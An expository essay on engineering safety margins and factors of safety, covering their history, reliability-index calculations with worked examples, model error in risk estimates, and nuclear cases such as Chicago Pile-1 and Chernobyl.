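# Risk With and Without a Safety Margin, and How People Judge Technological Hazards

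## What a safety margin is and how engineers came to require one

A safety margin is the difference between a system's expected load and the most it can carry before it fails. Engineers leave this margin so that the structure can survive a mistake, a bad batch of steel or unusual conditions. Builders have done this since antiquity, but people began to express the margin as a number and require it by rule only in the last two centuries or so. The practice has spread from bridges and boilers to aircraft, food additives and other fields where people must act on an estimate of danger that may be wrong.

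Two drivers on a motorway illustrate the idea. Both travel at 100 kilometres an hour, one three seconds (about 83 metres) behind the car in front and the other half a second (about 14 metres) behind. On almost every trip, both arrive safely. Suppose the car in front brakes hard, all the cars brake equally well, and a driver needs one second to reach the pedal. The three-second gap leaves two seconds to spare, enough for someone who was glancing at the radio. The half-second gap is too short even for an attentive driver. The tailgater may never have crashed before, but only because nobody ahead had braked hard.

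Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, use the "Three Second Rule" for drivers as a small example of what engineers do. The number three came from practice rather than from a calculation of the best balance between travel time and collisions, and it works well enough. Two seconds leave too little time for people whose reactions vary widely, four give more than drivers seem to need, and three is easier to count than 2.9999. Safety margins have often developed in the same way.

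### Load, capacity, hazard and risk

The load is what a system has to bear, such as weight for a rope, seconds of delay for the gap between two cars, or a dose for a human body. Its capacity is the most it can bear before it fails. The safety margin is the capacity minus the expected load, and the factor of safety is the capacity divided by the expected load. *Factors of safety* (2025), by an engineer who writes as Dr. Drang, calculates the factor for a wire rope one inch thick. The rope breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000, so its factor of safety is 103,400 ÷ 20,000, or about 5.2, and its margin is 83,400 pounds. A rope with a factor of 2 could bear twice the expected load, while one with a factor of 1 could bear no more than expected.

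If the true load exceeds its estimate by a fraction *a*, and the true capacity falls short of its estimate by a fraction *b*, a system with safety factor F fails once (1 + *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*) reaches F. A structure with a factor of 2 therefore stands even if the true load is nearly 100 percent above the estimate, or if the true capacity is only a little over half the estimate, provided the other estimate is correct. Smaller errors can cause failure when they occur together. A load 40 percent above its estimate and a capacity 30 percent below its estimate give 1.4 ÷ 0.7, which is exactly 2, so the structure fails.

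Most structures can fail in more than one way, and each way has its own safety factor. A horizontal beam, in Dr. Drang's example, can bend permanently, roll over sideways, buckle in one of its thin parts, or tear loose at a bolt or weld. The smallest of these factors determines how safe the beam is. Some margins aren't expressed as ratios, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. Aerospace engineers often use "margin of safety" to mean the factor minus one. Sometimes they first divide the factor by the one the rules require, so if the rules require a factor of three, a part with a margin of zero is three times as strong as its load.

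A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as ten tons hanging over a workshop floor. Risk combines the probability of a failure with its consequences, so a large hazard can carry a small risk if failure is improbable enough. People accept pencil leads that snap every week, as Dr. Drang points out, but would not accept car tyres that burst as often.

It is hard to know how probable a failure is. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) borrows a distinction from decision theory, where "risk" in the strict sense means that the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, and "uncertainty" means that they are unknown or not known precisely enough. Nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty. An engineer may know from past experience how often a valve fails, but not whether that rate will hold in a new plant.

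### Why a margin is different from a spare

People often confuse a safety margin with redundancy, which means having a second component that can take over when one fails. A single rope that breaks at 100,000 pounds has a wide margin when it holds a 20,000-pound load, but it has no redundancy, because the load falls if someone cuts the rope. Two ropes that each break at 25,000 pounds provide redundancy, since either can hold the load alone, but if one fails, the other has a safety factor of only 1.25. Two ropes that each break at 15,000 pounds provide no redundancy, because neither can hold the load alone.

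Hansson lists four practices that engineers in many fields share. They remove hazards where they can, for instance by using fireproof materials. They apply safety factors. They add devices that shut a system down when control is lost, like the handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. And they set independent barriers one behind another. The planned Swedish store for nuclear waste has a copper canister surrounded by clay and then deep rock, although by the usual probability estimates it would not need all three.

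The barriers help only if whatever breaks one leaves the next intact, and only if designers don't weaken one because they trust another. For example, the builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

Margins and safety devices can also back each other up. *The steam engine*, an early treatise on the subject, told designers to start from the greatest pressure the boiler could reach before steam escaped through the safety valve, and then to assume twice the actual load on that valve, because it could always be out of order.

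### From proportion to breaking weight

Until the late eighteenth century, according to ArcelorMittal's *Historical development of iron and steel in structures*, builders designed essentially by proportion. Their rules, some nearly as firm as a modern code, concerned shape and scale rather than strength. A wall built that way usually had a safety margin, but nobody could say how big it was.

In 1729, Bernard Forest de Bélidor, a French professor of military engineering, tried to find out whether the standard retaining walls that Vauban had prescribed for fortresses were wastefully thick or dangerously thin. He pictured the earth behind a wall as a stack of sliding wedges, each pushing horizontally at its own height, added up their leverage, and compared it with the leverage that would tip the wall over. At one point he multiplied the thrust of the earth by 1.25. This number is a poor candidate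 for the first factor of safety, although some modern writers credit him with it. Vernhes and Barakat (2016), in *Premices du dimensionnement geotechnique*, went back to the original text and found that Bélidor gave another reason for the number: it compensated for a wall profile without the buttresses that Vauban's walls had. He did have the idea of a margin, since he wrote in the same passage that it would be wrong to build walls in perfect balance with the earth behind them.

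Bélidor's calculation had a further weakness. His original model required colossal walls, so he halved the earth pressure, and the result then matched the walls he had set out to judge. He still found that the reserve shrank as the walls rose, because Vauban had made them five feet thick at the top whatever their height. On his figures, any wall above sixty feet should have fallen over. He argued that real walls rarely exceeded 35 or 40 feet and that layers of brushwood in the fill reduced the thrust.

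Engineers came to require a safety margin in the nineteenth century because of iron. Building Conservation's *19th-century Structural Ironwork in Buildings* describes how builders went on sizing masonry and timber by proven rules of thumb. No such rules existed for iron, so engineers had to calculate. To do so, they tested samples to destruction and kept working loads to a fraction of the breaking load.

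One early railway disaster shows both the rule and its limits. In 1846 the Chester and Holyhead Railway built a bridge over the River Dee at Chester, using cast-iron girders reinforced with wrought-iron bars along their sides. On 24 May 1847 the chief engineer, Robert Stephenson, ordered five inches of broken stone laid over the timber deck because he worried that hot cinders might set it on fire. That evening a girder broke under a passenger train and five people died. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* reprints much of the evidence.

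At the inquest an engineer named Henry Robertson told the jury that it was "an established rule in practice" to load a girder to no more than a third or a quarter of its breaking weight, a factor of safety of 3 or 4 in modern terms, and to load large girders even less. The newspaper report of his evidence garbles several figures, so the ones used here are those that agree with one another. Each girder should have broken at about 56 tons hung from its middle, which made the safe load for two girders, at a third of that weight, roughly 37 tons. The deck and the train together already exceeded this at nearly 42 tons, and the stone added the equivalent of 12½ more. The total was about 54 tons on a pair of girders that should have held 112, so the bridge had a calculated factor of safety of about 2 when it fell.

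Factors left out of the calculation used up the remaining strength. Robertson named the vibration of the whole structure, the pounding of the engine, and the chance that the two girders did not share the weight equally. He also thought that the way the reinforcing bars were attached had weakened the girders they were meant to strengthen, and Grace's Guide agrees. The jury blamed insufficient strength and added that more than a hundred similar bridges were in use or under construction.

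The government responded by looking for rules. Hansard for June 1847 records a recommendation that it appoint a commission with power to make experiments. In the meantime, every railway company received circulars with instructions to list its cast-iron bridges, prop up any doubtful ones and run trains over them slowly. The commission published a long report in 1849 with many tests on different grades of iron, and railways later replaced many such bridges with stronger ones of wrought iron or steel, as the National Railway Museum recounts.

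Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the most celebrated engineer of the day, thought setting rules was a mistake, though he himself avoided cast iron where he could. He told the commissioners that rules would fix in law "the prejudices or errors of today" and stop anyone from building better. He objected that a required number could stay in force after the reasons for it no longer held, and some people still make that objection.

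Engineers used factors of safety before the term existed. Hansson reports that the earliest use of "factor of safety" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* comes from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, and that the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* dates the first explicit factors to the 1860s, which is too late, since Robertson was citing an established fraction in 1847.

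Rankine explained that engineers keep the working stress below the material's strength "to provide for unforeseen contingencies", by a ratio taken from practical experience. His manual gives wrought iron a factor of 3 under a steady load and 4 to 6 under a moving one, with 8 for boilers and 10 for timber. Other engineers soon objected. *Modern Steam Practice* argued that wrought iron does not weaken at the temperatures of steam, so boilers seemed not to need a factor so much higher than other ironwork. When some of the reasons for a factor are unstated, a critic can easily refute the stated one and conclude that the whole allowance is waste.

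### From permissible stress to limit states

For about a century most engineers applied the factor through a permissible stress (force per unit of area). The designer divided the stress at which a material breaks by the factor, then checked by calculation that no part of the structure would exceed the result. *Working Stresses*, a page from an old builders' manual, allows wrought iron five tons per square inch in tension and four in compression. The permitted figure already included the factor, so a designer could use it for years without thinking about what the factor was for.

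Handbooks tabulated safety factors by material and by treatment. The *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* suggests 5 for steel in a quiet building, 15 for steel in a rolling mill, 6 to 25 for cast iron and 15 to 40 for brickwork, all only as a guide. Andrews (1924) wrote in *The Strength of Steel Frame Buildings* that designers of these buildings usually used a factor of four, and that many people misunderstood what it meant. A factor of four against breaking is a good deal less against permanent bending, which begins at a much lower stress, and Rankine had distinguished the two for that reason.

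Permissible stress has a deeper flaw. When loads oppose each other, a large safety factor on the stress can leave only a small margin on the loads themselves. For example, wind might pull up on the foot of a mast with a force of 100 while the mast's weight holds it down with 90. The anchor bolts carry the difference, 10, and a designer who wants a safety factor of 2 gives them a strength of 20. If the wind's pull turns out 10 percent stronger than expected, at 110, the difference doubles to 20 and the bolts reach their limit.

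The remedy is to apply the allowance to the quantities that are uncertain. Max Mayer, a German civil engineer, proposed something close to this in his 1926 book *Die Sicherheit der Bauwerke* (*The Safety of Structures*). He wanted engineers to calculate from limit forces instead of permissible stresses, and to use probability to choose the values in the calculation. He had written his doctorate on economy in concrete construction and had lectured on scientific management, so he probably cared about wasted material at least as much as about collapse.

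His approach grew into limit state design. A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer does its job. Examples are collapse and a floor that sags until the doors jam. The designer lists these conditions and checks each separately. Design codes adopted the approach a generation later. Perelmuter (2021) says the method has a seventy-year history, which puts its start in practice around 1950.

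In Britain, the engineer Alfred Pugsley supplied much of the reasoning. He worked on the R101 airship and then on aircraft wings at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, and became a professor at Bristol after the war. His *Concepts of Safety in Structural Engineering* appeared in 1951 and *The Safety of Structures* in 1966. When the Institution of Structural Engineers gave him its gold medal in 1968, it credited him with a general philosophy of safety based on the statistics of failure. On this view, engineers should derive a safety factor from how much loads and strengths vary, rather than inherit it from earlier practice. That same year, Pugsley reported on the partial collapse of Ronan Point, a London tower block, and the building industry reviewed its methods as a result.

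From the 1960s on, structural engineers split the single safety factor in two, as Dr. Drang recounts. Load factors multiply the expected loads, and resistance factors reduce the calculated strength. American practice multiplies the weight of the building itself, which designers know fairly well, by 1.2, and the less certain weight of people and furniture by 1.6. For steel beams in bending, it multiplies the calculated strength by 0.9.

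Suppose an office floor weighs 40 pounds per square foot and is designed to hold another 50 pounds per square foot of people and furniture. The adjusted load is 1.2 × 40 + 1.6 × 50, or 128, and dividing by 0.9 gives a required strength of about 142. The overall factor is 1.58, the ratio of that strength to the unadjusted load of 90. If the floor weighed 80 and the people and furniture 10, the total would still be 90, but the overall factor would drop to 1.38 because more of the load would be the floor's own weight, which is more predictable.

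Designers also build in some caution before they apply any safety factor. According to Clausen and Cantwell, they commonly base the calculation on a strength that 95 percent of samples exceed and a load that only 5 percent of cases exceed. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), in the Institution of Structural Engineers' journal, notes that designers now use computers to calculate loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent, then add 50 to 100 percent, and questions how much of this is science and how much "black art".

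### Aircraft, where weight is the enemy

Aircraft designers could never use a safety factor as large as a bridge builder's. In the 1920s and early 1930s, they sized airframes for a few extreme conditions, such as pulling out of a dive or flying upside down, and spread the loads over the wing without regard to aerodynamics (Modlin and Zipay, 2014, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*). Designers later settled on a single ratio of the load at which the structure may break to the largest load expected in service. American regulations set that ratio at 1.5 for aircraft, and various spacecraft have used 1.4 (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*).

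By the late 1970s some engineers wanted to replace the 1.5 safety factor with reliability calculations. Muller and Schmid, in a report for the US Air Force, expected such calculations to spread but thought designers would keep needing some factor because it "still covers many contingencies".

A strength factor does little against metal fatigue, the slow cracking of metal under repeated loads that are each too small to break it. Wöhler measured fatigue on railway equipment in the nineteenth century, and aircraft designers have dealt with it in two ways. One is safe-life design, where the margin is unused service life. Designers test specimens until they crack, apply a factor to the result, and retire the part well before it should fail.

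In a damage-tolerant design, engineers assume that the part already has a crack when it enters service. They calculate how fast the crack would grow and schedule inspections so that someone finds it before the part breaks. Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can see to the size at which the part breaks. Inspections every 4,000 flights give about three chances to catch it. The margin is the time the crack takes to grow between those two sizes, and it gives no protection if no one inspects the part.

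### Typical factors and why they differ

| System | Typical factor | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft structure | 1.4 | Weight is extremely costly; engineers test and analyse heavily |
| Aircraft structure | 1.5 | Weight is costly; loads are well known; inspection is strict |
| Members of a building | about 2 | Loads are well understood; neighbouring members can share them |
| Pressure vessels | 3.5 to 4 | Failure is sudden and violent |
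| Passenger-lift ropes | roughly 8 to 12 | Ropes wear and bend constantly, and people hang from them |

The size of the factor depends on how well designers know the load and the strength, how much the system deteriorates in use, how bad a failure would be, and how much weight and expense extra strength would add. A small airliner part may go through tens of thousands of take-offs and landings, and manufacturers know the worst loads closely because so many identical aircraft fly. An aircraft with a factor of 5 throughout would probably be too heavy to take off. Engineers know less about the conditions a spacecraft will meet than about an airliner's, but they use a lower factor for spacecraft because every kilogram has to reach orbit.

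Systems shouldn't be ranked by their safety factors alone, because the factor a system needs depends on how much uncertainty it has to cover. An airliner can use a factor of 1.5 because it gets testing, quality control and maintenance that nobody applies to a garden wall. NASA's standard, *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware*, sets minimum factors, and a project can go lower only if an engineering risk assessment justifies it.

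Spare strength also has disadvantages outside engineering. Hansson notes in an encyclopedia entry that bones, crab claws and tree stems all have measurable safety factors. A thick trunk survives storms even after insects have damaged it, but in a crowded wood a taller, thinner neighbour may block the tree's light.

### What a factor is meant to cover

Standard accounts of structural mechanics, which Hansson summarizes in *Safe Design*, name five sources of failure that a safety factor should compensate for:

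- Loads higher than the designer foresaw, such as an office stacked with paper.
- Materials worse than the designer foresaw, because of a poor casting or years of wear.
- Imperfect theory of how the thing fails. The sums for the Dee girders treated the train as if it were standing still.
- Ways of failing that nobody knows about. Dr. Drang's examples are the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which collapsed because engineers had misunderstood the load, and the Liberty ships of the Second World War, whose steel hulls cracked in a way the profession had not understood.
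- Human error, for instance a slip in the design.

Unforeseen loads and poor materials largely reflect variation, which an engineer with enough data can describe by probabilities. But data are scarce for the extreme cases that matter most. Two standard probability curves may fit the strengths of a hundred steel samples equally well and still give very different estimates of how often a very weak sample turns up.

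Imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error are instead forms of model error, meaning a mistake in the theory or assumptions behind an estimate rather than chance variation within them. Hansson argues that it is hard to see how a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and having no lifeboats would then be disastrous.

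That argument has no obvious stopping point, because any calculation may be wrong and no ship can carry everything. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson conclude that both methods have a use. Probability estimates help engineers decide which dangers to address first and compare remedies, while safety factors also guard against dangers that nobody can meaningfully quantify.

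Toxicologists developed much the same safety factor independently. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Regulators now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by 10 for the differences among humans. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever exchanged ideas about the method. That two fields arrived separately at the same crude remedy suggests that the problem is general.

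Extra strength against one kind of failure may do nothing against another, as the Dee bridge and Tacoma Narrows both illustrate. It can also do harm, as heavier bars in the wrong place would have done on the Dee bridge. A safety factor therefore protects against an unknown danger only if the strength it adds also resists that danger.

A structure without a safety margin can also stand for a long time. *Bridge Disasters in America*, written when at least forty bridges a year were falling in the United States, observed that hundreds more were standing only because they had not yet happened to carry a load that would break them, though one could come at any time. From the road, they looked like sound bridges. Safety margins are a matter of degree, since no structure can absorb every error and few can absorb none. Two activities can have the same low estimated chance of disaster, but if that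 estimate is somewhat wrong, the risk stays low only for the one with a margin.

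## Why two systems with the same failure estimate can be unequally dangerous

Structural engineers can estimate a system's chance of failure from four numbers: the average load, the average capacity, and how widely each varies. Two very different systems may have the same estimate. If the true load turns out to be higher than expected, one can become thousands of times more likely to fail than the other.

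### The reliability index

Suppose that load and capacity vary independently and that each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The system fails when the gap between them, capacity minus load, falls below zero. The average gap is the safety margin. The standard deviation (sd) measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average, and its square is the variance. The gap also follows a normal distribution, and its variance is the sum of the variances of load and capacity, since a change in either can narrow the gap.

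The reliability index, written β, is the average gap divided by the gap's standard deviation:

β = (mean capacity − mean load) ÷ √(capacity sd² + load sd²)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average gap between capacity and load and zero, where failure begins. The chance of failure is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average. The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit the index to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell and warn against reading an index of 4 as one chance in 10⁴. The correct figure is about 3 in 100,000. The shortcut gets worse at higher values, and an index of 6 means about one in a billion rather than one in a million.

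System A has an average capacity of 200 (sd 20) and an average load of 100 (sd 15). Its average gap is 100, the standard deviation of the gap is √(400 + 225) = 25, and its index is 4. System B has an average capacity of 110 (sd 2) and the same average load of 100 (sd 1.5). Its average gap is 10, the standard deviation of the gap is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, and its index is also 4. Both should fail about 3 times in 100,000, although A's factor of safety is 2 and B's is 1.1.

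Now suppose that the engineers misjudged the average load and everything else is as they thought.

| True average load | Chance that A fails | Chance that B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as estimated | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 105 | 7 in 100,000 | 2 in 100 |
| 110 | 16 in 100,000 | 50 in 100 |
| 115 | 34 in 100,000 | 98 in 100 |

An error of 15 is less than one standard deviation of A's gap but six standard deviations of B's. At a load of 115, A is about ten times as likely to fail as its designers believed, but it still rarely fails, while B fails almost every time. The true load would have to be double the estimate for A to have a 50% chance of failing.

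B may still be a reasonable design. It needs little more than half of A's capacity, and it is just as safe if its load really does average 100 and hardly vary. If all the standard deviations were twice as large as the engineers thought, both indexes would fall to 2 and both systems would fail about 2 times in 100. A is safer when the error is a fixed amount, such as 15 unexpected extra tons.

Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, a report for NASA, derives the index this way and rewrites it in terms of the factor of safety. Extra strength can therefore stop helping, because the index can never exceed the average capacity divided by its standard deviation, however large the factor. If a material's strength has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, the index stays below 3.4 and the chance of failure stays above about 4 in 10,000. The bell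 curve exaggerates this effect, because it gives even a very strong material some chance of having negative strength. Even so, a designer with an erratic material may gain more from better quality control than from using more of the material.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The standard deviations leave out model error, which matters most when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. They point out that an expert who calculates a chance of disaster has really calculated the chance of disaster given that the argument is sound. The full chance has a second term:

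P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's estimate were 10 percent, the same correction would make almost no difference.

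Suppose the designers of A and B each have a 1 percent chance of having underestimated the average load by 15. By the formula, A's overall chance of failure rises only from 3.2 to 3.5 in 100,000, while B's rises to about 1 in 100, nearly 300 times A's. The two teams are equally likely to have made the mistake, but A's margin lowers the chance that it leads to failure.

The rate of flaws in serious arguments is hard to estimate. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Many such errors change no conclusion, and a safety report on a dangerous experiment should get more checking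 than an ordinary paper, so a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is an informed guess.

They sort flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In a model error, in their narrower sense, scientists apply a good theory to an incomplete description of the situation. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons in March 1954 and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In other cases the theory itself is inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity helps to keep it warm.

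Their main test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the planet. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the yearly chance of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the whole argument had about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, more than a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. The researchers corrected for this and got a lower figure, under one in a trillion per year, which was consistent with the original conclusion despite the flaw in the argument.

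According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself. The published safety analysis he co-wrote gave no probability and was better structured. Its arguments were that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep an electric charge that would have made their effects visible in nature, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars still ruled out rapid destruction of the Earth. Each argument is a backup in case the one before it fails, much like the barriers around nuclear waste.

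Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a one-in-a-billion estimate should raise it, even though a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the danger, because the estimate has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They also reject the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that harmless. They answer that without any mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They conclude that even if there is a 90 percent chance that their own method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise about a hundredfold.

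The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which they admit is the hardest number to estimate. In their own example, lowering that chance from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total to about 2 in a billion, only twice the report's figure. Finding a flaw in a proof of safety leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe without the proof, which may be very little for a new technology, but the flaw is not itself evidence of danger. The formula is better at showing that a tiny estimate shouldn't be trusted than at providing a new one.

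### Safety factors or probabilities

Many engineers want to replace safety factors with calculated probabilities, even though model error matters this much. Their best argument is that a designer who knows only the safety factors of two structures may think them equally safe when one fails far more often. System A has a factor of 2 and fails 3 times in 100,000. Elishakoff works through another structure with a factor of 2 that fails about 14 times in 100, because loads several times the average are fairly common.

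Safety factors can also preserve forgotten assumptions. According to a NASA paper on structural reliability, the aircraft factor of 1.5 goes back to about 1932, when the usual aluminium alloy broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to bend permanently. That ratio was a property of one alloy, but it became a general rule. Acar, Kale and Haftka calculated in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that this factor alone would leave a failure chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and that certification tests and cautious assumptions about materials brought it to about 1 in 10 million. Anyone who attributed the safety of airliners to the factor of 1.5 would greatly overrate it, and might cut the tests.

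Probabilities also help designers decide where to put their effort. Elishakoff proposes taking a safety factor that engineers already accept for one kind of failure, calculating the reliability it implies, and setting the factors for other kinds to match. This moves strength from where there is too much to where there is too little. In the later book *Safety Factors and Reliability* (2004), Elishakoff warns that the traditional factors "can create a false feeling of security".

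Defenders of safety factors answer that the probabilities depend on things nobody has measured. Suppose a part has a fixed strength and carries a load whose standard deviation is 5 percent of its average. By Elishakoff's formulas, a safety factor of 1.21 gives a failure chance of 1 in 100,000 if the load follows a bell curve. If the load follows a lopsided curve with the same average and spread but more very high values, the chance is about 1 in 400. Engineers seldom have enough data on extreme loads to know which curve is right. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* finds that two design codes that are about equally easy to justify can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude, and calls for one standard code. A standard code would make designs comparable, but the calculated probability still would not be a forecast of how many buildings will fall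 down.

People's behaviour is even harder to include in a calculation. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and that no one can give a meaningful probability for how people will respond to a design they have never used. A large enough safety margin helps whether or not the designer foresaw the response.

Neither method handles blunders well. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing for the Institution of Structural Engineers, argue that adjusting safety factors mostly affects cost and everyday performance, while gross mistakes in design or construction pose the greatest danger to the public. It is hard to check who is right from experience, because most structures never collapse and, according to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown.

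In practice, engineers have combined safety margins with reliability calculations. They use these calculations to help set the load and strength factors in the Eurocodes, the European design standards. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project in Munich, aims to find the "hidden safety" in the codes' cautious simplifications so that builders can use less material. The savings could be large, but some of that hidden strength may be protecting against errors that the new calculations also miss.

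The probabilists' strongest reply is that a complete estimate would include every uncertainty, including model error, so A and B would never have received the same number. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts this in principle but notes that practising engineers still add other protections, such as designing a building so that the loss of one part doesn't bring down the rest. Doorn and Hansson go further and argue that in most applications uncertainty prevents anyone from calculating an objective probability of failure. That seems too pessimistic for failures that happen often enough to be counted, such as leaking valves, but they are probably right about the rare disasters that matter most, where a safety margin protects against uncertainties the estimate cannot capture.

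### Half a percent from a runaway reaction

Nuclear reactors look like a counterexample, because every power reactor runs within just over half a percent of a runaway reaction, and most have done so for decades without disaster.

In a reactor's chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1. In a reactor built of uranium and graphite, a generation lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so even a factor of 1.0006 would double the power about every second if all neutrons were released immediately.

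About 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium fission are delayed. The fragments of split nuclei release them after anything from a fraction of a second to about a minute. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is 1.0006 times as large as the last, but the immediate neutrons alone multiply by only about 0.994, which is too little to sustain the reaction. The reaction can therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive, which gives operators time to respond. Once the factor passes about 1.0065, a point called prompt criticality, the reaction no longer needs the delayed neutrons. At a factor of 1.01, power would grow about thirtyfold every second.

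The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team understood this when they started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university sports ground on 2 December 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, If Anyone Builds It's companion page to a book warning against superhuman AI, lists what the pile lacked, beginning with a containment building. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at Chicago, did not ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. But before the last control rod moved out its final twelve inches, Fermi announced that the radioactivity would climb without leveling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, and he shut the pile down.

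Fermi stopped at a multiplication factor of 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from criticality to prompt criticality, which gave him a safety margin of more than ten to one. He also knew where the limit was, could see how fast he was approaching it, and had minutes to react. According to the page, understanding prevented a disaster, and conventional precautions would have done little. That conclusion is fair but incomplete, because Fermi's low power and slow approach were precautions too, and the page concedes that an unknown effect could have appeared as the reaction grew.

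In September 1944, the first full-scale reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started up and then faded out within a day. The reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well, and nobody had allowed for it. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel channels, but the engineers at DuPont distrusted such exact figures and had built 2,004, about a third more than the calculations justified. Filling the extra channels with fuel overcame the xenon and saved the project.

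Xenon also played a part at Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986 the crew of reactor 4 were about to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The power had fallen far below the planned level, and xenon was suppressing the reaction. To keep it going, the crew withdrew nearly all the control rods. The rules required the equivalent of at least fifteen rods in the core, but later calculations put the number at about eight. The crew had no instrument that showed this reserve continuously.

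At Chernobyl, the reactor's design turned a depleted reserve into a catastrophe. In this type of reactor, graphite slowed the neutrons and the cooling water absorbed some of them, so when water boiled away the reaction sped up, which boiled more water. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Engineers had seen this happen at a sister plant in Lithuania in 1983. When a Chernobyl operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down, and within seconds the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

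The gap to prompt criticality was about the same in Chicago and at Chernobyl, or slightly smaller at Chernobyl because plutonium in used fuel yields fewer delayed neutrons. The size of the gap, about half a percent, is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself. Some research reactors can even be pulsed past prompt criticality on purpose, for a fraction of a second, because their fuel weakens the reaction as soon as it heats up. A narrow margin can be safe if disturbances die away and operators can see how much of it remains. At Chernobyl disturbances grew, and the shutdown system used up the remaining margin.

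### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. If they had wrongly ruled this out and a bomb had set it off, nobody would have been left to correct the mistake. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, did a calculation and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview. Horgan published the full interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

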